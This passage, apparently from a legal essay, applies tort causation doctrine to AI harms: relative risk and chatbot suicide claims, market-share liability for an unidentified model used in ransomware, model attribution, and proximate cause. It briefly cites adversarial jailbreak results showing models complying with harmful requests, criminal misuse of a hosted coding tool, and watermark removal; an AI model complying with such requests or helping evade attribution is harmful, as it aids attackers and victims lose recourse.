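The formula depends on comparing groups that are otherwise alike. If lonely people use chatbots more than others do, and also have more crises, a relative risk of 1.4 may be due entirely to loneliness.

Even a perfectly fair comparison usually gives only a minimum for the probability of causation. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, prove that this probability lies between the formula's answer and an upper limit, which is normally 100 percent for rare harms. In the example, the true figure could be anywhere from 29 to 100 percent. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) explains that a relative risk below 2 means only that we cannot be sure the probability exceeds 50 percent. Kozinski's claim that it "actually tends to disprove legal causation" therefore does not follow. A plaintiff with no other evidence loses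 on either view, because she has the burden of proof. But if she has other evidence, such as a transcript, the low figure should not count against her.

One reason for the gap is timing. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins objected in 1988 that the usual calculation leaves out people who would have fallen ill eventually but fell ill sooner because of the exposure. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, notes that courts count an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise have come later. Suppose the chatbot adds 4 new crises and brings forward 6 of the other 10, all within the study period. The totals are still 14 with the chatbot and 10 without it, but the chatbot caused or hastened the crises of 10 of the 14 users, or 71 percent.

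Commentators disagree about how often this matters in practice. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of the manual that American judges consult on science, lists faster onset as a situation where the doubling rule is unreliable. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) answers that researchers can calculate relative risk separately for each period after first exposure. If a product brings cases forward, the early periods should show a larger excess. That works for a common disease, but 14 cases divided among several periods leave very few in each. Hastening a harm by a month also justifies much smaller damages than causing it outright.

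The second reason is that a product may protect some people while it harms others. Suppose the chatbot prevents 6 of the 10 crises that would have happened anyway and causes 10 new ones. The total is again 14, including 10 that the chatbot caused. This is plausible for chatbots, though few people would expect it of asbestos. In a 2025 trial by Heinz and colleagues, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, 210 adults with psychiatric symptoms either used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or waited. Depressive symptoms among the depressed users fell by 51 percent on average, clearly more than in the waiting group. Therabot was built for treatment and staff monitored it, so the result does not carry over directly to a general-purpose chatbot. Still, a product with real benefits could have an average effect near zero and seriously harm a minority of its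 users.

A plaintiff can also argue that the average does not apply to her. Kozinski gave the example of a study in which smoking raises the risk of a birth defect by half. A mother who never drank might show that smoking more than doubles the risk among non-drinkers. In the chatbot example, suppose people with no psychiatric history have a background rate of 3 in 100,000 and the chatbot adds the same 4 cases. The probability of causation for such a user is 4 ÷ 7, or 57 percent. For people with a serious psychiatric history and a background rate of 30 in 100,000, it is 4 ÷ 34, or 12 percent. If the chatbot instead multiplies everyone's risk by 1.4, the probability is 29 percent for both groups. Much of the argument over prior illness in cases like the Raines' is therefore about whether the product adds to an existing danger or multiplies it, which can't be determined from a study that reports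 only averages.

### Paying for part of the loss

Courts could instead pay each plaintiff in proportion to the probability of causation. Assume that each crisis costs $1 million and that 100,000 people used the chatbot:

| Rule | Who is paid | Each receives | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Nobody | $0 | $0 |
| Proportional recovery | The 14 who had a crisis | About $286,000 | $4 million |
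| Payment for the added risk alone | All 100,000 users | $40 | $4 million |
| Perfect knowledge | The 4 whom the chatbot harmed | $1 million | $4 million |

Proportional recovery makes the company pay for the harm it did, which gives it the right incentive to take care. But 10 people receive money for crises the chatbot did not cause, and the 4 whose crises it did cause receive less than a third of their losses. Paying for risk alone has the same total, but courts would not want to hear 100,000 claims for $40 each.

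Judges have mostly confined this kind of reasoning to medical negligence, where many American states allow a claim for loss of chance. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts doctor failed to investigate a patient's stomach complaints, and the patient died of gastric cancer. The jury found that the patient had a 37.5 percent chance of survival at the time of the doctor's negligence. Under the ordinary rule, his family would have recovered nothing for his death, since he would probably have died anyway. The state's highest court treated the lost chance as an injury in itself and upheld an award of $328,125, which was 37.5 percent of the full damages of $875,000. It limited the ruling to medical malpractice, where survival statistics are often reliable and patients go to doctors to improve their odds.

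The House of Lords reached the opposite result in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), by three votes to two. A doctor had dismissed a lump under Malcolm Gregg's arm as harmless, and the nine-month delay in treatment cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42 to 25 percent. He recovered nothing for the lost chance. Baroness Hale, in the majority, worried that lawyers could recast almost any injury claim as a claim for a lost chance. Defendants would do so too, because a patient who shows a 60 percent probability that negligence caused the injury now recovers full damages, and under a proportional rule the defendant would ask for a 40 percent reduction.

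The clinic patient, whose first calculation came to about 45 percent, would recover either nothing or nearly half her loss, depending on the rule. *Matsuyama* could help her against the doctor or the clinic, but a software developer has no patients, so a court would have to extend the doctrine to cover developers. In the ransomware case, the doctrine also fits the hospital better than the developer, because the delayed treatment took away a measurable chance of survival.

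### Small exposures to asbestos

Asbestos plaintiffs can usually prove general causation, but they breathed fibres from many companies' products over decades, and nobody can tell which fibres led to the cancer. *Lohrmann v. Pittsburgh Corning* (1986), a federal appeals decision, requires proof that the plaintiff worked near the defendant's product regularly and over an extended period. This "frequency, regularity, proximity" test filters out trivial contact without requiring a measured dose.

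California went further in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997). A plaintiff there can prove causation by showing, to a reasonable medical probability, that the defendant's product was a substantial factor in the total dose and hence in the risk of cancer. The plaintiff does not have to show which fibres caused the cancer. The court upheld a verdict in which the jury assigned Owens-Illinois 1.2 percent of the fault.

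Texas courts require much more evidence of causation. Timothy Bostic died of mesothelioma at about 40, having used Georgia-Pacific's drywall compound as a child and teenager, and a jury attributed 75 percent of the causation to the company. A Texas appeals court threw out the award of more than $11 million for lack of evidence of causation, and the Texas Supreme Court affirmed in *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific Corporation* (2014). Justice Willett, writing for the majority, accepted that small amounts of asbestos can cause mesothelioma and that the family did not have to pass a strict but-for test. But he reasoned that everyone breathes some asbestos, and that an "any exposure" theory would count a defendant's dose of 2 on top of a background of 5 as a cause, but not a background of 20 in another town. He therefore required evidence of the approximate dose from each defendant's product. Justice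 Lehrmann, dissenting, objected that the majority had conflated *Havner*'s doubling of risk, which was one way to prove causation with group statistics, and the substantial-factor test, which describes what a plaintiff has to prove.

These rules would matter in a case where the user had confided in several chatbots, as OpenAI says Adam Raine did. Under *Rutherford*, a jury could hold each developer responsible for a real contribution to the user's decline. Under *Bostic*, the family would need to separate one product's share from the rest. This is easier than with asbestos because chat logs record every message and its time, whereas a retired pipefitter has to remember brands from forty years ago. But counting messages measures the dose only if harm builds up with use, and a single reply about a method of suicide could matter more than a thousand harmless ones.

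### What researchers have measured about AI

Existing studies of chatbots and mental health are far from giving a relative risk for suicide or psychosis. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, is a randomised trial in which 981 participants used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. Every participant also had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show what would have happened without one.

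A plaintiff could still use this design because it compares versions of a product. Careless-aspect causation requires that comparison, since the relevant alternative to a carelessly designed chatbot is often a better chatbot rather than no chatbot. Technology companies commonly test two versions of a product on randomly chosen users, and plaintiffs can demand the results during litigation. Those results may be better evidence than any study published in a journal.

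Surveys can reach many more people but give weaker evidence of causation. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis et al., 2026) reports a survey of 20,847 adults in spring 2025. About 10 percent used generative AI at least daily, and they had roughly 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. If AI caused all of that difference, the probability of causation would be about 23 percent (0.3 ÷ 1.3), or somewhat less, because odds ratios overstate relative risk when a condition is common. But the survey measured use and mood at the same time, and depressed people may turn to chatbots more. A judge who follows *Havner* would find the survey insufficient because of both the low probability and the survey's design. Under *Milward*, an expert might use it as one part of an argument for general causation.

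Detecting rare harms requires very large studies. Researchers need about 1.2 million people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a relative risk of 1.4 when the background rate is 10 in 100,000, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. In a four-week trial of 981 people, the expected number of such cases is less than 0.01. Only the developers have records on the scale required. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million people a week if there are 800 million users. That figure indicates how many people in danger use the product, but without a comparison group it can't show whether the product put them in danger. Finding out would require linking usage records with medical or death records, under strict privacy protection.

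Hong and colleagues (2026) used a stronger design to study AI and biological weapons in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Leading models outperform experts on written biology tests, but this does not establish that they help a beginner at a laboratory bench. From June to August 2025, the researchers had 153 novices attempt tasks that together model producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), and the difference was not significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range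 from 0.74 to 2.62.

If someone attacked a city with a virus made with an AI model's help, the developer would certainly cite this trial, because its comparison with the internet fits the defence that the attacker could have succeeded without the model. But with only nine successes in all, the trial cannot rule out a sizeable effect, and at the top of the range the formula gives 62 percent. The trial also measured average results for beginners over eight weeks, while a real attacker might be a trained biologist who worked for a year. If the police found the attacker's conversations with the model, a jury could learn much more about specific causation from those than from any average. Hong and colleagues measured help with laboratory work, so their results don't apply directly to the hacker in the ransomware case, though a similar trial with computer-security tasks would be cheaper to run.

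Evidence about AI models also goes out of date quickly. Bendectin stayed on the market for 25 years, long enough for researchers to study it repeatedly. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model in the MIT trial, from ChatGPT in February 2026, less than two years after its release. By the time Hong and colleagues published, developers had released stronger models than the study's novices had used. A study of a 2025 model is still good evidence about a death in 2025, but for a later injury, the developer can argue under *Havner* that the plaintiff's exposure differs from the one studied. Preserved weights would let experts repeat laboratory tests on a retired model, but nobody can recreate its use by millions of people, and a study that begins after a lawsuit is usually too late.

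### Suing as a group

No single family can pay for a study of two million people, but in group litigation thousands of plaintiffs can share the cost. In the US federal courts, one judge can handle similar cases from across the country until they are ready for trial, and can decide for all of them at once whether the evidence of general causation is good enough for a jury. AI cases suit this arrangement in one respect, because any fault in a model is common to all its users. But the users' conversations and histories differ. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the US Supreme Court rejected a nationwide asbestos class action partly because its members had been exposed to different products, for different lengths of time, and had different illnesses.

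Suing together does not by itself lower the burden of proof. If the probability that the chatbot caused the harm is 29 percent for each of fourteen plaintiffs, all fourteen still lose, even if everyone agrees that it harmed about 4 of them. A settlement can avoid this problem because the parties may divide the money in any way the judge approves. The Agent Orange fund paid veterans with total disabilities, and the families of those who had died, without requiring proof that the herbicide was the cause. About 52,000 people received an average of $3,800.

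## When no one can tell which model was used

The family in the ransomware case doesn't know which of four models the criminal used, whereas people who blame a chatbot for an illness know which chatbot they used. Each of the four developers can truthfully say that the criminal probably used another developer's model. Ordinarily, the family would have to identify the right model. American courts have made a few exceptions to that rule since the 1940s, and English courts have made one.

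### Two careless hunters

In November 1945 Charles Summers was hunting quail with two other men, Tice and Simonson. The two men fired at the same bird, towards Summers, from about 75 yards away, and a pellet hit him in the eye. They were using the same type of gun and size of shot, so nobody could tell whose pellet it was. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California held each man liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that the pellet was not his. Both had been careless towards Summers, and both would have escaped liability under the ordinary rule.

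Lawyers call this alternative liability. It normally applies only if every possible source was careless and all of them are in court. The family knows only that at least one of the four developers skipped its misuse tests. The others may have been careful, and a careful developer has done nothing to justify making it prove that its model wasn't used. The rule would help the family more if the police seized the criminal's laptop, found accounts with two developers that had both skipped the tests, and could not tell which account had produced the attack code.

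### From DES to lead paint

Until 1971, doctors prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. It caused cancers and precancerous growths in some of the patients' daughters, often more than a decade later. About 200 companies had made it using the same formula, and by then few mothers could find out which company's pills they had taken. Judith Sindell, one of the daughters, had a malignant tumour removed and sued several of the makers.

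In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the majority of the Supreme Court of California declined to apply the hunters' rule as it stood, because only five companies were involved in the appeal and another company might well have made the pills. It instead created market-share liability. If a plaintiff sues companies that together sold a "substantial share" of the drug, each must pay the percentage of her damages that matches its share of sales, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it started making DES after Sindell was born.

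The fairness of this rule depends on having many cases. Suppose a company sold 10 percent of all DES and 1,000 daughters each win $1 million. The company probably injured about 100 of them, so it would owe about $100 million if every injury could be traced to its manufacturer. It would pay the same total by covering 10 percent of every judgment. Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that in any single case a company would pay even though it had probably played no part in the injury. His objection is stronger in the ransomware case, because overpayments and underpayments can't balance out when there is only one death, but it would be weaker after thousands of similar attacks.

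The Supreme Court of California later held in *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985) that 10 percent of sales was not a substantial share by itself. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the court ruled that each company owes only its own share, so if the companies in court sold 90 percent of the drug, the plaintiff recovers 90 percent of her loss.

In the New York Court of Appeals' *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), Chief Judge Wachtler adopted shares of the national market, partly because Californian lawyers had spent years trying to measure smaller ones. New York also refused to let a company escape by proving that its pills were not the ones the mother took. LexPlug's *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co*, a summary of the case, points out that this bases liability on a company's contribution to the public risk rather than on ordinary causation. The states that accepted collective claims over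 DES therefore ended up with quite different rules:

| State | How the court sets a company's share | Can a company escape by proving it was not the source? | Does the plaintiff recover everything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Share of sales | Yes | Only the shares of the companies in court |
| New York | Share of national sales | No, if it sold DES for use in pregnancy | Only the shares of the companies in court |
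| Washington | Equal shares, reduced for any company that proves a smaller one | Yes | Yes, if at least one company cannot prove its share |
| Wisconsin | The jury's view of the risk each company created | Yes | Yes |

Washington's rule would be hard on a developer of downloadable weights. If two developers that host their models proved from their records that they had 30 and 20 percent of the market, a third developer with no usage records would bear the remaining 50 percent.

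Wisconsin's Supreme Court extended its rule to lead paint in *Thomas ex rel. Gramling v. Mallett* (2005). Steven Thomas had lead poisoning as a child and could not tell which companies had made the white lead pigment in the paint. The companies' recipes varied, but lead was the harmful ingredient in all of them. The companies objected that Thomas had already settled with insurers for two of his landlords, but the majority answered that payment by one wrongdoer does not excuse another. Besides sales, Wisconsin juries could consider whether a company had tested its product, warned of the dangers or merely followed its competitors. Juries could easily consider the same facts about AI developers.

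Thomas gained little from the decision. His jury found that he had swallowed the pigment but that it had not injured him, according to CVN, a service that records trials. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin’s “Risk-Contribution” Theory in Reversing $6 Million Lead Paint Verdict* reports that the state legislature effectively overruled the decision in 2011. The legislature tried to make the change retroactive, but a federal appeals court found that this would violate the state constitution, according to Hamilton Consulting. The statute now limits such claims to products that are chemically and physically identical, and the plaintiff must sue companies that together made at least 80 percent of those products sold in the state. Claims over competing AI models could hardly meet the requirement that the products be identical.

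### Why New York refused for guns

Handguns are a closer comparison for the ransomware case, because a criminal stands between the maker and the victim. Stephen Fox's friend shot him and left him permanently disabled. Nobody found the gun, which the friend had apparently bought from the trunk of a car. Fox joined a federal lawsuit against 49 gun makers. The plaintiffs argued that the makers had oversupplied states with weak gun laws, knowing that criminals elsewhere would get the surplus. A jury awarded Fox and his mother about $4 million, and the trial court divided liability among the makers according to their share of national sales. The three makers that the jury held responsible for Fox's injury together had 13 percent of the market, so they owed about $522,000.

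The federal appeals court then put two questions to New York's highest court, which answered no to both in *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001). The first was whether the makers owed these victims a duty of care in how they marketed and distributed guns. Judge Wesley rejected the duty because it might extend to every gunshot victim and because each gun had passed through a distributor, a shop and often several later owners or a thief. The plaintiffs had also not shown that different marketing would have prevented the shootings. He left room for a claim against a maker that keeps selling to a distributor it knows, or should know, is supplying the illegal market.

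A developer that publishes its weights can make much the same argument. The argument fits a developer that hosts its model less well, because the criminal is its own customer and it can close the account. Whether the crime relieves the developer of liability as a superseding cause is a separate question.

The other question was whether liability could be based on market share. Wesley said it could not, because guns are not identical and investigators can often identify the maker. More importantly, each company had marketed its guns differently, so its share of sales did not measure how much it had contributed to the illegal trade. He added that missing evidence alone does not justify such an unusual remedy. In a footnote, he suggested that even a successful plaintiff should recover only for the extra risk that careless marketing created. The trial judge had estimated that risk at 33 percent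 but awarded damages as if it were 100 percent.

### England's exception for unprovable causes

English judges have based liability on risk rather than sales. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had breathed asbestos dust while working for several careless employers, and later developed mesothelioma. No one could show medically whose dust had caused the cancer. The House of Lords held each employer liable because it had materially increased the risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, but within months Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma. The courts also applied the *Fairchild* exception in *Sienkiewicz*, although only one employer had been careless and the rest of the asbestos came from the general atmosphere.

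The family in the ransomware case would have trouble using this exception. Every employer in *Fairchild* had exposed the actual victim to asbestos, whereas three of the four models probably had nothing to do with the attack on this hospital. Lord Hoffmann made a similar distinction in *Fairchild* when he discussed the drug DES, reasoning that a drug bought in one shop is no riskier because another shop also sells it. He left open whether English law should adopt market-share liability for such cases.

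### Testing the conditions on AI models

American courts that allow market-share claims generally look for interchangeable products, a shared defect, defendants who together account for most of the market, and a plaintiff who, through no fault of their own, cannot identify whose product caused the harm. The ransomware family clearly meets only the last condition.

Judges use "fungible", the legal word for interchangeable, loosely. Rostron (2004), in *Beyond Market Share Liability*, found that it can mean products do the same job, can't be told apart, or carry the same risk. He argues that only equal risk justifies dividing liability by sales. The other two meanings help explain why nobody can identify the maker.

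Models that are equally useful to a criminal are unlikely to carry equal risk if their safeguards differ. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues tested the same kinds of adversarial text on several companies' models. GPT-3.5 complied with about 87 percent of their harmful requests and Claude 2 with about 2 percent. Both models are long out of date, but the result shows how much models of the same period can differ.

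Courts can sometimes correct for such differences by measuring market share in another unit. Rostron reports that one court allowed a market-share claim over the gasoline additive MTBE, although gasoline contained anywhere from 2 to 15 percent of it. If shares are measured in gallons of the additive rather than gallons of gasoline, a given share can represent the same risk for every company. But another court refused a claim over benzene because gasoline contained between zero and 5 percent of it, which suggests that judges have no settled method.

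AI models contain no harmful ingredient that a court could measure in this way. A court could count users, but most of them never write code. Counting queries would give more weight to heavy use, though one company's automated customer-service system might send more queries than all criminals combined. Downloads are an even worse measure, since one copy may serve a single hobbyist or a firm of thousands. In *Sindell* the relevant market was only the DES sold to prevent miscarriage. The closest equivalent here would be requests for help with hacking. Developers that host their models could estimate the number of these requests from their logs, but developers of downloadable weights could not.

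It is also difficult to find a defect that all four AI models share. Every DES pill had the same chemical fault. All four models may be able to find weaknesses in software, but security engineers need that ability to protect hospitals. If the developers were careless, it was in how they tested, guarded and released their models, and they probably did these things differently, much as the gun makers marketed their guns differently. The family would have a better argument if all four models had relied on the same faulty misuse filter.

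Four developers are easier to bring to court than 200 drug companies. With so few defendants, a court might even revive a theory that the *Sindell* majority rejected for DES. In *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972), a federal judge was willing to treat six makers of blasting caps as jointly controlling a risk, because they made up nearly the whole American industry and had left some safety work to their trade association. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to develop and share safety practices. But sharing practices falls short of handing over safety decisions, and many developers of downloadable models do not belong to the Forum. Some are Chinese companies that an American court may struggle to reach. If it could not reach them, the family would bear those companies' shares of the damages under California's rule.

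The family did nothing to lose the evidence. The criminal hid it, or the model left no records. Even so, market-share liability may not help them. Rostron quotes a draft of the third Restatement under which it is suitable only for products that cause harm after a long delay, and ransomware works immediately. New York's judges were also unwilling to make an exception for missing evidence alone.

### When sales mismeasure the risk

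Rostron would keep proportional liability but drop the requirement of equal risk. Courts could adjust each company's market share using product tests or expert estimates of how dangerous its product is. He had worked for a gun-control group and represented its side in several gun cases, but the method does not depend on one's view of guns.

Suppose that three models account for 50, 30 and 20 percent of relevant use, and that the third is five times as likely as the others to comply with the criminal's request. Multiplying each share by its relative likelihood gives 50, 30 and 100, for a total of 180. The third model's share of the risk is therefore 100 ÷ 180, or 56 percent. For a death that justifies $1 million in damages, the developers would pay roughly these amounts:

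| Model | Share of use | Share of risk | Payment by use | Payment by risk | Payment for careless extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 28% | $500,000 | $278,000 | $0 |
| Second | 30% | 17% | $300,000 | $167,000 | $0 |
| Third | 20% | 56% | $200,000 | $556,000 | $444,000 |

If liability is divided in proportion to use, the developer of the most popular model pays two and a half times as much as the developer of the most dangerous one. The last column applies the New York court's suggestion about extra risk. The assumptions are that the first two developers were careful and that, with proper care, the third model would have complied no more often than theirs. The third developer's carelessness then accounts for 80 of the 180 units of risk, or 44 percent.

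Judges are reluctant to find liability on bare statistics, so the 56 percent figure may not be enough for the family to recover the full $1 million from the third developer without a special doctrine. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), an unidentified bus had forced a driver off the road. Massachusetts' highest court rejected the driver's claim even though the defendant had the only licensed bus route on that street. The family would also have to prove careless-aspect causation, and 44 percent is not enough.

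The example also assumes that criminals choose models in the same proportions as everyone else, but they probably look for the most compliant one, which would raise the third model's share further. Experts could test how readily each model complies, but they would have to guess how often criminals chose it.

Rostron proposed using gun crimes in which police had traced the weapon to divide liability for those in which they had not. The same method would be biased for AI. Hosted models leave records that downloaded ones often don't, so the traced attacks would make hosted models look more dangerous than they are. Rostron also accepts that proportional liability cannot help when only one company's product has the defect. If only one of the four developers was careless, the family would again have to prove that the criminal used that developer's model.

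Some proposals for AI would pool liability differently. In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), the law professor David Vladeck suggested treating the companies behind a driverless car as a common enterprise when nobody can determine what went wrong. An expert group advising the European Commission made a similar recommendation in 2019 for companies that jointly supply parts of one technological system. These proposals would help a victim who knew which product was involved but not which part had failed. They do not make rival developers pay for harm caused by each other's models, which the ransomware family would need.

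### What can identify the model

If the criminal used a hosted model, the developer's logs are usually the best evidence. The family's lawyers could demand records from all four developers and search them for the attack code. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude Code tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, and to extort money from them. It could describe the operation in detail because it had hosted the model. Logs can show which model was used even if the criminal opened the account under a false name, but not if the developer has deleted them.

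Investigators may be able to identify the model from saved conversations or downloaded weights on a seized laptop, or from the malicious program itself. In August 2025 the security firm ESET found ransomware whose code named the model it contacted while running, OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-20b. The program turned out to be a research prototype from New York University. But a criminal who asks a model for code in advance can delete the conversation, and the finished program need not name any model.

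Developers can also add a watermark to a model's output. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes software that slightly favours certain words according to a secret pattern, so that anyone with the key can test whether those words appear unusually often. The method works best on long passages of ordinary prose and less well on computer code, which leaves less freedom in the choice of words. Someone who runs downloaded weights can also leave the watermarking software out. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang et al., 2023) proves that, under fairly general assumptions, a determined attacker can remove any watermark of this kind without noticeably harming the text.

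A program's style can help identify the model that wrote it without the developer's cooperation. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray et al., 2025) describes a classifier that picked the right one of five leading models about 95 percent of the time. That is far above the legal threshold, but every program in the test came from one of those five models. If there is an even chance that the criminal used some other model, a match is right only about 48 percent of the time on average (0.5 × 0.95). The criminal may also have edited the code or combined several models' work. A stylistic match could therefore support other evidence, but a judge should hesitate to let a jury rely on it alone.

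### The reward for being untraceable

These methods work much better on hosted models than on downloaded ones. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse incentive. If a criminal attacks with a downloadable model, the victims will find it harder to prove which model was used, so requiring proof of causation can favour the riskier kind of release.

The numbers in this example are invented to show how strong the effect could be. Suppose an attack would cause $10 million of harm. Hosting the model creates a 1 percent chance of an attack, and victims could trace 80 percent of such attacks to the developer. Publishing the weights raises the chance to 2 percent, but victims could trace only 10 percent. If the developer pays for all the harm from traced attacks, its expected liability is $80,000 for hosting (0.01 × 0.8 × $10 million) and $20,000 for publishing (0.02 × 0.1 × $10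 million). Publishing therefore doubles the expected harm but cuts the developer's expected liability by three quarters.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence partly corrects this problem and strict liability does not. Under negligence, a developer that publishes dangerous weights without good reason is more likely to lose on breach. He is right that this shifts liability in the right direction, but it helps only when someone identifies the model. Suppose that in the example juries find the hosted developer careless a quarter of the time and the publishing developer careless every time. Expected liability is then $20,000 for each, although publishing still causes twice the harm.

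Judges could make the developer bear the consequences of missing evidence. In *Cook v. Lewis* (1951), another case about hunters, Justice Rand of the Supreme Court of Canada reasoned that a wrongdoer who has also damaged the victim's ability to prove the claim should have to clear himself. The *Sindell* majority did not blame the drug companies for the fact that nobody could identify the pills, because this was mainly due to the passage of time. It is easier to blame a developer that releases weights knowing that no one will be able to trace their use. Still, Rand was writing about people who had already committed a wrong, and publishing weights is often reasonable.

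The European expert group proposed a narrower rule in 2019. Producers would have to build in record-keeping where proportionate and technically feasible, and if the records were missing, courts would presume whatever those records should have proved. This would work well for hosted models, but developers of downloadable weights could argue that record-keeping is not feasible because users can remove it. Courts could hold those developers liable by share of risk without tracing which model was used, but only if they could estimate how many criminals use each model.

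## Foreseeability and proximate cause

A plaintiff who has identified the model and proved that the developer's carelessness made a difference can still lose on proximate cause. Proximate cause is a judgment about which of the resulting harms the developer should pay for. Duty is the separate question of whether the developer had to protect people like the plaintiff.

Courts use foreseeability to decide duty, breach and proximate cause, which causes much confusion. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, describes these uses in American negligence law. On duty, a judge considers whether the defendant could have foreseen harm to the plaintiff or to people in the plaintiff's position. On breach, jurors consider how likely and how serious the foreseeable harms were, and what precautions were available. On proximate cause, they compare the harm that occurred with the foreseeable harms.

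### From direct consequences to risks

English judges once asked only whether the harm was direct. In *Re Polemis* (1921), dock workers in Casablanca knocked a plank into a ship's hold, where leaking tins had released petrol vapour. The plank struck a spark and the ship burned. Arbitrators found that nobody could have anticipated the spark, although a falling plank could obviously do some damage. The Court of Appeal made the ship's charterers pay for the whole loss, about £196,000, because the fire followed directly from a careless act. This rule helps victims of surprising accidents, but it would help the clinic patient less, because "direct" meant roughly that no independent cause had come between the careless act and the harm.

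The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Australia, rejected *Polemis* in *The Wagon Mound* (1961). A ship's crew had carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and burned the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's charterer could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. Some fouling of the wharf was foreseeable, but fire was a different kind of damage, so the wharf's owner lost.

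Five years later, the owner of some ships damaged in the same fire sued the same charterer and won. This time the evidence showed that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small but real risk of fire. The wharf's owner had good reason not to press that point. Its own men had been welding above the oil, so proving the risk would have suggested that they were careless, and under the law of the time their carelessness would have defeated its claim. An integrator that sues a developer would face a milder form of this problem, because evidence that the model's faults were obvious would also suggest that the integrator was careless to build on it.

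In *Palsgraf*, the case of the exploding parcel at the railway station, the judges disagreed about whether the victim had to be foreseeable. Cardozo, writing for a four-to-three majority, held that she did: "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed." Andrews, in dissent, argued that everyone owes a duty to the world at large, and that a careless person may have to compensate anyone who gets hurt. He would have limited liability by weighing factors such as foreseeability, distance in time and space, and whether the harm followed in a natural and continuous sequence. The clinic patient would meet Cardozo's test if the developer knew that its customers built medical products, since patients are the people whom medical tests protect.

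Section 29 of the third Restatement uses the risk standard, under which a wrongdoer is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In the standard example, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. Giving her the gun was careless because she might shoot someone, not because it was heavy, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe. German courts reach similar results by asking what the rule the defendant broke was meant to prevent.

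The risk standard limits liability even where careless-aspect causation is clear. Suppose the medical tests the developer skipped would have delayed the model's release by a month, and during that month a delivery robot running on the model hit a cyclist. If the developer had run the tests, the robot would not have hit the cyclist that day, so the careless part of the developer's conduct made a difference. But medical tests are not meant to protect cyclists, so the cyclist's claim would fail under section 29 unless the developer had been careless in some other way.

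### Kind, manner and extent

Courts generally require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the way it came about or how bad it was. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the vapour exploded and burned him badly. The House of Lords held that burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them, and that the explosion was merely an unexpected way of getting burned.

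In the American case *Derdiarian v. Felix* (1980), a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a construction site. The car hit a worker, who was burned by boiling-hot liquid and caught fire. He sued the contractor for failing to secure the site, and New York's highest court held that the jury could find the accident foreseeable even though nobody would have predicted those details. If the details had to be foreseeable, hardly any defendant would be liable, because every accident is unique when described closely enough.

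Whether the extent of the harm was foreseeable matters even less, as with the fragile skull. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), a splash of molten metal burned a worker's lip and set off a fatal cancer in tissue already prone to it. His employer had to pay for the death because a burn was foreseeable.

These rules weaken one defence that AI developers are likely to raise. Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, expected developers to argue that nobody can predict exactly how a learning system will respond to its users. Kowert thought the argument would probably fail under *Derdiarian*, because the exact response is part of the manner of the harm. The route by which a model's weights produce a bad dose is also part of the manner of the harm. A developer can know that a patient might get too much of a drug without being able to trace that route.

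### How broadly to describe the harm

The outcome then depends on what counts as a "kind" of harm, and courts have no fixed rule for that. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, decided a year after *Hughes*, a cover slid into a bath of extremely hot liquid. A worker could foreseeably have been burned by a splash. Instead, the heat caused a chemical change in the cover, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned him. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, and he lost. That is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*, which treated an explosion as only a different way of being burned.

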